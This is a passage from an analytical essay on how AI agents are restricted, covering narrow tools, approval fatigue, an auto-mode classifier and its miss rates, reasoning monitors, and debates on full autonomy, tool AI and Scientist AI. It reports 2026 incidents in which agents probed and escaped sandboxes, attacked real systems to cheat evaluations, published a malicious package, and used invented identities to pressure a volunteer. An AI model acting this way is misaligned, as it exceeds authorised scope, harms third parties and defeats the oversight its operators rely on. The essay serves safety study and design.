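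Calls to narrow tools are also easier to check before they run. Suppose a customer service agent has a tool that refunds an order, and ordinary code limits refunds to $50 each and 20 a day. The agent can then lose at most $1,000 a day through refunds, whatever it has read or learned. These limits would have reduced the damage from the agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation that came to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. If the agent issued refunds through a browser instead, the harness would have to work out which click issued a refund and for how much.

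However, someone has to build each narrow tool, while a browser already works with almost every website. A company whose refund system is an old web page may find it cheaper to give the agent a browser, but will then have to supervise the agent more closely.

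## Do the restrictions hold in practice?

A company that gives an agent a browser can no longer restrict it with a short list of tools. It has to rely on the model's training, on instructions and human approval, or on software that blocks an action regardless of what the model writes. These restrictions usually go untested because the agent never tries to exceed them. In 2026 several agents tried to, and the organisations running them published detailed accounts.

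### What developers train models to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, which consists of the Spec and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously, and gives respect for human autonomy as one reason. In September 2025 OpenAI added that an agent must keep to an agreed scope, which covers the intermediate goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the resources it may use. The company updated the Spec again in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

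Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution. Anthropic's safety goals include that its models follow this document and "do not autonomously cause harm". In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight or take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary, when something blocks a long task, of reasoning that would conveniently let it finish, and to take special care before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply. If Claude can't do the task within the rules, it should report that.

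Later that year, a model called Claude Mythos 5 made almost the same mistake when it reasoned that it was in a simulation and attacked real systems.

A written rule affects a model only through training, and training can also teach the model to break the rule. If a reinforcement learning task is impossible, or its scoring program has a flaw, cheating may be the only way to get the reward, and training then makes cheating more likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to check them, and flagged over 10% of the tasks for such faults.

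To find out how much such tasks matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause this behaviour, but it doesn't show how much harm a few flawed tasks do when mixed with many sound ones. Anthropic doesn't think flawed tasks are the only cause.

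### Instructions that conflict, fade or only describe

An instruction can be tailored to a specific job in a way that general training can't, but the model still has to follow it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which ask participants to publish results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

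A sandbox should have prevented the model from publishing its results, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published them. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked and returned to the user.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions helped. In one case, each of the model's steps looked acceptable alone, but together they defeated a security check. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

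The wording of an instruction matters too. In the cyber evaluations in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems, the prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access and did not specify which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead. This instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas a false description of the environment gives the model a reason to think that any system it reaches is simulated.

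### Approval fatigue and automation bias

A person asked to approve each action may notice what the model has missed, if they read the request. After approving dozens of harmless commands, people tend to stop reading, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to trust an automated system despite signs that it is wrong. In a laboratory flight task in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with an automated aid missed many events that the aid failed to flag, while people without it caught nearly all of them. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but automation bias could get worse as agents become more reliable, because users will have less reason to doubt them.

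Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

To test how carefully people read approval requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from approval fatigue.

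The testers had no code of their own at risk, so the owner of a real project would probably do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval as the default. But people would have to do many times better than the testers did for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

People seem to pay attention to some requests for approval. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections must be about preference rather than danger, but a plan gives the user something to judge. It may be better to ask people to approve a few plans than many single actions.

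Many users had stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### A second model in the user's place

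Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March. The mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August.

In auto mode, the login agent can read files and edit auth.ts without review, because the programmer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Changes outside the project, along with most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, the second model that stands in for the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and the classifier isn't exposed to a stranger's email that the agent reads.

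The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reasons about the case at more length and decides again. Anthropic measured the effect of each stage:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real cases) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
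| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage makes auto mode far less annoying but lets through more than twice as many of these actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

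When an action is blocked, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. This partly addresses the risk that a persistent agent will treat a restriction as another bug to fix.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 that it let through, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

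Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of planted attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

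Auto mode is stronger than training alone because the harness enforces the block whatever the agent writes. But it relies on another model to choose what to block, so it is less certain to stop a particular command than a rule that always denies it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study is consistent with this advice, since someone reviewing one important change is more likely to stay alert than someone on their fiftieth request.

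### Which limits failed in the 2026 incidents?

In three of the four main sets of incidents, a limit outside the model was supposed to restrict what it did. In the fourth, the testers relied on the model's own judgement. All four settings differed from ordinary use in important ways.

| Case | Limit that was meant to hold | What happened to it | How the setting differed from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
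| OpenAI's long-horizon model | A sandbox that blocked outside access | The model overcame it | OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally |
| Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Agents overcame it | The tasks involved hacking, and production safeguards and monitors were off |
| Anthropic's evaluations | A test environment without internet access | A misconfiguration left it connected | The tasks involved hacking, and cyber safeguards were off |
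| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The model's own judgement about whom to target | AISI had set no technical limit on this | The tasks involved hacking, internet access was on and cyber safeguards were off |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the clearest case of agents overcoming an enforced limit. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the tests, agents found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to their sandboxes, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They used the service to communicate and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

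OpenAI gave two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, six days at its offices to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat the evaluation's scoring. OpenAI could redact the investigators' account, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

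Difficult tasks seem to have caused much of this persistence. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got it.

The agents also had a poor grasp of what counted as permission. One agent stopped because it doubted it should attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Other agents declined to take part. Requiring approval doesn't work as a safeguard if an agent accepts it from any other agent, so OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

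Anthropic's evaluations used exercises, built by an outside partner, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The machines were connected to the internet by mistake, so Claude could reach real systems without escaping. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in July, and the company later found a fourth. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it.

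At first Anthropic considered these closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that the systems were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and changed the evidence available to it. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection gave Mythos 5 the opportunity to attack, but its training should have stopped it.

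The older model Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

AISI connected its agents to the internet to find out what the models could do under realistic conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, and the agents didn't try to break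 out of the sandbox that protected AISI's systems.

Human approval worked here, although it failed badly in Anthropic's study. The volunteer was judging a single proposal from a stranger and had reason to be suspicious, whereas a programmer using Claude Code gets a stream of requests from an assistant that is nearly always harmless.

### Failures in ordinary use

The failure rates from these tests don't apply to ordinary agents, which aren't instructed to attack anything. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The mistakes it has logged by coding agents are less dramatic. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

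Such mistakes can still be serious. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of the company's agents from shutting down about 2,000 running programs, and another from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload to a private drive failed.

In November 2026, thezvi reported that a personal Claude agent belonging to an employee of the consultancy Accenture had run on a secure US Department of Defense network for two months before anyone detected it. The agent reportedly sent passwords or keys and a map of the network to a high-risk website. A restriction on the agent itself would have helped only if the employee had set one, so the network depended on its own controls to block or detect the agent.

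### Faults of configuration, or a sign of growing capability?

Engineers can arguably prevent most of these incidents with measures they already understand. Anthropic's evaluations needed a closed connection, and AISI's needed tighter limits on what agents could reach. When Anthropic searched recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had used.

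OpenAI's figures also support this view. In a new test modelled on the July evaluation, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's harness and standard instructions. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running during the July evaluation. The company says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

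OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch something unfamiliar. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents can communicate. If one agent in 1,000 still tried to break out, about ten out of 10,000 would try, and any of them could pass a working method to the rest.

A second reading is that restrictions fail as models become more capable. OpenAI had tested the sandbox in the Hugging Face case and considered it sound, but its agents got out by combining unknown flaws. The long-horizon model's sandbox had the same weakness when earlier models used it, but they gave up before finding it. AISI writes that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider this quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

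These readings conflict less than they seem. A connection that was harmless with one model became a fault when a more persistent model used it, though nobody had changed the configuration. Engineers can correct each fault, but they have to keep finding new ones before the next model exploits them.

More capable models don't always behave worse, however. Anthropic ran several models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the result because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The improvement is encouraging, but a 30% failure rate is still far too high for training to be the only safeguard.

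Engineers can also correct a fault only after someone notices it, which in this case took much too long. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, although an internal team had seen some of this activity in late May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

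The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic because an April incident went undetected for about three months, until the company reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. AISI reacted faster, stopping its runs within an hour of an alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

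Several imperfect safeguards can together be much stronger than any one of them, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. If one safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and another independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had examined in depth, and a monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation, so a second monitor of the same kind would probably have added little. The classifier from auto mode, which ignores the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents. A closed internet connection would have prevented all three, whatever the models or monitors concluded.

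## Should highly autonomous agents be withheld altogether?

Because restrictions on agents sometimes fail, some researchers think developers shouldn't build the most autonomous agents at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. All four worked for Hugging Face, and they published the paper more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

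Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The more control a user gives up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. Semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, provide most of the benefit.
3. Nobody can make full autonomy acceptably safe.
4. So developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

Mitchell and colleagues are a little more cautious than this summary suggests. They claim only that semi-autonomous agents have "a more favorable risk-benefit profile", depending on the task and on how people are involved, and report finding no clear benefit from full autonomy. They think full autonomy is unsafe mainly because an agent free to write and run any code could override whatever control people had kept.

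To support the claim about risk, they collected descriptions of agents from research, news reports and companies' marketing, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. More autonomy brings both benefits and harms for some values. For example, an agent that makes its owner more efficient can also make errors that take hours to find. They judged that more autonomy only increases the risk to privacy, safety and security. An agent that can make purchases from a bank account, for instance, can also empty it. The review is a good list of ways agents could cause harm, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

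### Which agents are fully autonomous?

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They put it at the top of a scale with five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What each path does |
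| Tool call | How to use a function | Which functions to use |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

By this table, most coding agents are already fully autonomous. The login agent, Claude Code and Codex all qualify once they write a new test and run it. But the definition also requires an agent to go beyond predefined constraints, and Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox. Claude Code comes much closer to meeting that requirement when it runs on an ordinary laptop in the mode that skips nearly all permission prompts.

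The scale also measures something closer to agency than autonomy. A coding agent that asks permission before every command is at the top level because it writes new code. An agent that pays invoices all year without supervision is one level lower if it can use only the functions its developer provided, even though most people would worry about it more.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but defines full autonomy differently. It uses an older scale on which a level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and no person responsibly oversees it.

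No popular agent is sold as a system that chooses its own objectives. OpenClaw decides at each wake-up whether anything needs doing, but it works from a checklist that its user can edit. An agent can still begin to set its own objectives during a run, even if its developer never intended it to. For example, nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. They adopted that goal because they expected it to help them with an evaluation.

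Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit on their position because some of their arguments would apply however good AI became. But their position is milder than their title suggests. They accept autonomous AI under responsible human oversight, and leave developers to decide what responsible oversight means for each use.

### Is the control that people give up worth anything?

One objection to the claim that risk rises as people lose control is that their control is often only nominal. In Anthropic's study, testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so removing reviewers like them would add little risk.

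People can even make a system worse. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, strong players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also doubts that airline pilots make flying safer overall, because human error causes most accidents. This example is much weaker because accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

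Mitchell and colleagues describe a case where human control did matter. In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared separate warning systems and realised it was a false alarm. They had independent evidence and a very strong reason to check it. Someone approving dozens of shell commands in an afternoon usually has no independent evidence and no comparably strong reason to check.

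So the claim about risk is plausible if it refers to control that people can really use. When human approval is only a formality, that is a better reason to replace it with a check that works than to give the agent more freedom, because the agent may still be dangerous.

### Does useful work require full autonomy?

Another objection is that semi-autonomous agents lose too much of the benefit, because people are slow. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If an agent works for time *a*, a person reviews for time *r*, and a better model makes the agent *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

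(*a* + *r*) / (*a*/*s* + *r*)

Suppose the agent needs 50 minutes for a job and the review takes another 10. Even an infinitely fast agent could make the whole job only six times as fast, since the review would still take 10 minutes. In Gwern's example from high-speed trading, a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, so speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its overall speed.

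But people can keep control without approving each action. Trading firms let software buy and sell by itself within automatic limits on prices and amounts. Those limits are essential. In 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and regulators later found that the firm's automatic controls had been inadequate. A trading program with good limits is semi-autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, and it is still fast enough for its users.

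The objection is stronger when nobody can foresee which actions will be useful. A spacecraft near Mars may have to wait more than half an hour for an answer from Earth, which is too long if something breaks. But engineers can still decide beforehand which systems an onboard agent may change and what it must do if it is unsure. For most of the work people now give agents, a fast agent in a sandbox seems to keep most of the benefit.

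Adewumi and colleagues give a different answer to the complaint that people are slow. They argue that removing people from the work leaves them with nothing meaningful to contribute. That may be a good reason to keep people involved, but it concerns the value of work and doesn't show that their involvement makes the agent safer or is worth the time it takes.

### Can full autonomy be safe in a narrow domain?

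An agent that solves maths puzzles on a computer with no network connection can write and run any code without putting anyone at much risk. This may be a case where full autonomy is safe, although Mitchell and colleagues could argue that the missing connection is a predefined constraint, so the agent isn't fully autonomous.

This reply works, but it makes their position quite modest. If any effective limit makes an agent semi-autonomous, they oppose only agents without effective limits, and few people would defend giving those to the public. The hard question is then which limits are effective. OpenAI thought the sandbox in the Hugging Face case was sound until its agents escaped. Those agents were designed to be semi-autonomous, but for a few days they were close to fully autonomous. A developer who accepts the argument therefore has to find out whether an agent can escape its limits, and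 check again with each more capable model.

Nobody has shown that full autonomy can never be made safe; the incidents show only that present methods sometimes fail. But an agent with no enforced limits has only its training as a safeguard, and training is still far too unreliable to be the only one. Mitchell and colleagues' position is therefore well founded for today's general agents, though their argument gives little support to a permanent prohibition.

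### Tool AI: systems that advise instead of act

Long before language model agents existed, researchers debated a more drastic restriction, under which AI would only give advice and people would do all the acting. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and wanted to give it goals friendly to people. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his critique in which he proposed tool AI as an alternative.

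Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best, leaving the driver free to ignore it. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P* given the data *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool reports *A* to its user, along with the likely results and the alternatives. The login agent would become a tool in this sense if its loop printed each tool call for the programmer instead of executing it.

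Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could be divided in this way. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because it wouldn't be trying to get the user to accept its advice.

He considered the objection that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool can work with the data it has and recommend what else to collect. If its recommendations prove reliable in some domain, people can let it skip some review steps there. He also accepted that someone might build an agent anyway to gain power, but he thought the answer was security measures to stop them, since a person that reckless would be unlikely to use a theory of friendly goals.

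In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, treated such a tool as a planning oracle, a system that answers questions about what to do. An oracle is risky because its user may not understand the answer. A reader of Karnofsky's critique illustrated this with a joke program that takes the goal "peace on earth", works out the best action and invites the user to press Enter. The user, who can't foresee what the plan will do, approves it, and two years later only crickets are left.

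Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that a tool may advise its user to turn it into an agent. If the user asks for the best plan that uses their resources, one of the best resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Why tools are under pressure to become agents

Gwern makes two arguments against tool AI. The economic one is that people want results more than advice. Passengers, for example, would rather have a car that drives itself than excellent directions. A company that lets software act will also tend to beat one that waits for people to approve the software's suggestions. Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain.

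The other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can use what it has already found to choose what information to collect next. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program broke a feature. An agent can test the version in the middle, rule out half the changes, and repeat, so it finds the fault in 10 tests. A system that had to list all its tests in advance would need 1,023 to be sure of finding it.

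Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do everything a tool can, and it will do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act, which the incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt. It also covers only performance, whereas Karnofsky preferred tools because they seemed safer.

The example of the broken feature doesn't require an agent either. A tool could recommend one test at a time, and a programmer could run all ten and get the same result more slowly. Much of an agent's advantage in intelligence is therefore an advantage in speed, though in a job with thousands of steps, that speed would determine whether anyone finished.

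### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the economic pressure might instead lead to comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. His favourite example is a translation system, which might contain a great deal of knowledge about philosophy and geophysics and still do nothing except translate text.

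In this model, producing new services is itself a service. Some systems help people specify, build and test others, so AI can speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. The services can include agents, provided each has a limited task. Drexler therefore thought general agents that transform themselves would add little, and that the incentives to build them appeared "remarkably small".

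This proposal is much less restrictive than tool AI. It lets software act, and relies on keeping tasks narrow and separating a system's development from its use.

### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 say about these predictions

Karnofsky was right that the same system can often work as a tool or as an agent. One model can run a chatbot or a coding agent, and a coding agent that needs manual approval is close to a tool. But he thought tool mode should be the default picture of advanced AI, and people connected models to external tools almost as soon as they could. According to a LessWrong comment, *AGI isn't just a technology*, within a few weeks of the release of OpenAI's programming interface in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.

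Gwern's economic prediction has been the most accurate. Claude Code's move from manual approval to automatic review is a clear example. The prediction about intelligence is partly right. Models learn a lot from reinforcement learning on long tasks, and they perform better when they can act and see the results. But they still get much of their knowledge from predicting text, which involves no action.

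Competition also hasn't removed every limit. Most agents in Anthropic's usage data had at least one apparent safeguard, and the companies that dropped manual approval added sandboxes and classifiers. The pressure so far has been to let agents act without waiting for people, which is not quite the same as pressure to remove all restrictions.

Drexler was right to separate learning from use. The weights of deployed models mostly stay frozen, and even Cursor releases each update as a new version. He was wrong about specialisation, as he acknowledged in 2023 in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined a separate system for each service, but one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

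He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them, but he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than a well-organised group of agents with limited tasks. Current products are somewhere in between. They often divide a job among helper agents and use a separate classifier to review actions, but the same general model may fill all these roles.

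### Scientist AI

Tool AI is a way of using a system that could also act as an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes a "Scientist AI", a system designed from the start not to be an agent.

They think that agents are inherently selected for self-preservation, which would bring powerful ones into conflict with people. They doubt that training AI to imitate people is safer, because people are agents too. But Drexler argues that a system whose task ends soon gains nothing from preserving itself or gathering resources, however intelligent it is. The disagreement depends largely on whether training on long tasks gives a model goals that outlast them, which nobody has settled.

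A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. It doesn't rely on a single theory. It weighs each by how probable it is, given the data:

*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

where the sum is over all the theories.

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that a backup exists and the chance of lasting harm is 1%. The other is that this is the only copy and the chance is 60%. The Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 1%, and might let the agent delete the only copy.

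The design leaves out several things that agents have:

- **Goals.** Training aims at accurate probabilities, so the system should have no preference about what happens in the world.
- **Persistent state.** It has no lasting goals or plans that could make its answer to one question a step towards something later.
- **Action.** It answers questions and does nothing else.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging by accident. They suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail around agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The guardrail would serve a similar purpose to the classifier in auto mode.

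A limit on each action wouldn't be enough for an agent in a persistent loop, because small risks add up over a long run. The harness would also have to track the total risk and stop the agent when that total reached a set limit.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the Scientist AI. The leading agents still run on general models that developers have trained to act. To compete with those models as a guardrail, a Scientist AI would have to estimate harm more accurately than they do, and quickly enough to check an agent's actions as it works. Its estimates would also have to stay accurate for actions unlike those in its training data, because that is where a guardrail is most needed.

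### Does a loop turn a Scientist AI back into an agent?

Anyone with access to a good enough question-answering system can put it in a loop:

```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    ask which available action is most likely to achieve the goal
    carry out that action
    add the result to the data
```

The program as a whole pursues a goal, even though its answers come from a system without goals. Drexler similarly observed that language models can lack goals of their own and still readily play the part of an agent that has them. If the Scientist AI were very capable, the program could be too.

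The objection is correct, but it doesn't remove all the benefit. Someone has to write the loop, and the goal is in a line that people can read and change. That is better than a goal learned in training and hidden in the weights. If the system's probabilities can be trusted, the program can also use it to check for side effects before each step. The design can't prevent misuse, because a criminal can write the loop as easily as anyone else and leave out the check for side effects. Whoever runs a Scientist AI would therefore have to restrict access to it, much as they would with an agent.

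### Does withholding agents store up ability for later?

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that withholding agents could make them more dangerous when they arrive, because models can continue to improve in the meantime. Early agents would plan badly, and people could learn from their mistakes, but agents that appeared after years of progress in planning and forecasting could use all of that progress immediately.

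The post adds that some improvements to models help future agents more than they help people. Improving a model's planning from poor to human level does little for people, who can already plan that well, but gives an agent an ability it would otherwise lack. The post discusses restricting agents while promoting models that only advise, but predicts that researchers will build agents anyway. It therefore raises the possibility that people should instead speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners.

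Language models became agents themselves, whereas the post imagined separate agents that would consult them. The first ones, such as AutoGPT, were feeble. This supports the argument in one way, since their users learned about the problems of persistent loops without much harm. But that opportunity has largely gone, because current agents are capable enough to do serious damage.

The argument for withholding agents is that delay gives researchers time to make them safer. OpenAI, for example, used a pause in internal access to its long-horizon model to add a monitor. Researchers can also study unreleased agents in sandboxes, so withholding an agent from the public needn't stop them from learning about it.

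Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much of it developers later make up. Suppose they withhold agents for *D* months and then, because the models have improved in the meantime, recover a fraction *c* of the lost time. People gain *D* months before powerful agents spread and lose *cD* months afterwards. If a month of safety work is worth *e* in the early period and *l* in the later one, the net gain is

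*D*(*e* − *cl*)

If developers recover half of the delay, withholding agents is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than twice as much as an early one. A later month might well be worth more than that, because researchers could study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. But it might be worth less if everyone were too busy responding to incidents. Nobody knows these quantities, and people who disagree about withholding agents often seem to assume different values for them.

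Researchers could measure some of this by running models from several past years in the best current harness, with as few restrictions as a sandbox safely allows. If the older models do nearly as well as new ones, a lot of their ability had gone unused, and withholding agents probably stores up more. If the older models gain little from the harness, the stored-ability argument is weak. This test would measure how fast unused ability builds up, unlike a measurement of today's deployment overhang.

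Developers' records of faults would help show whether a delay is useful. If most serious faults appear in testing, engineers can work on them during the delay, but if most appear only when millions of people use an agent, withholding it mainly postpones their discovery. If agents of the same capability caused much less harm after a pause than before it, that would also be strong evidence for delay.

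The argument that withholding agents lets their abilities build up until a sudden release is strongest if all the restrictions end at once. A developer can instead release a withheld agent to a few users, with few tools, and gradually give it more freedom. A sudden release is then likely only if a competitor releases its own agent or someone steals the withheld one and releases it.

### Granting autonomy by degrees

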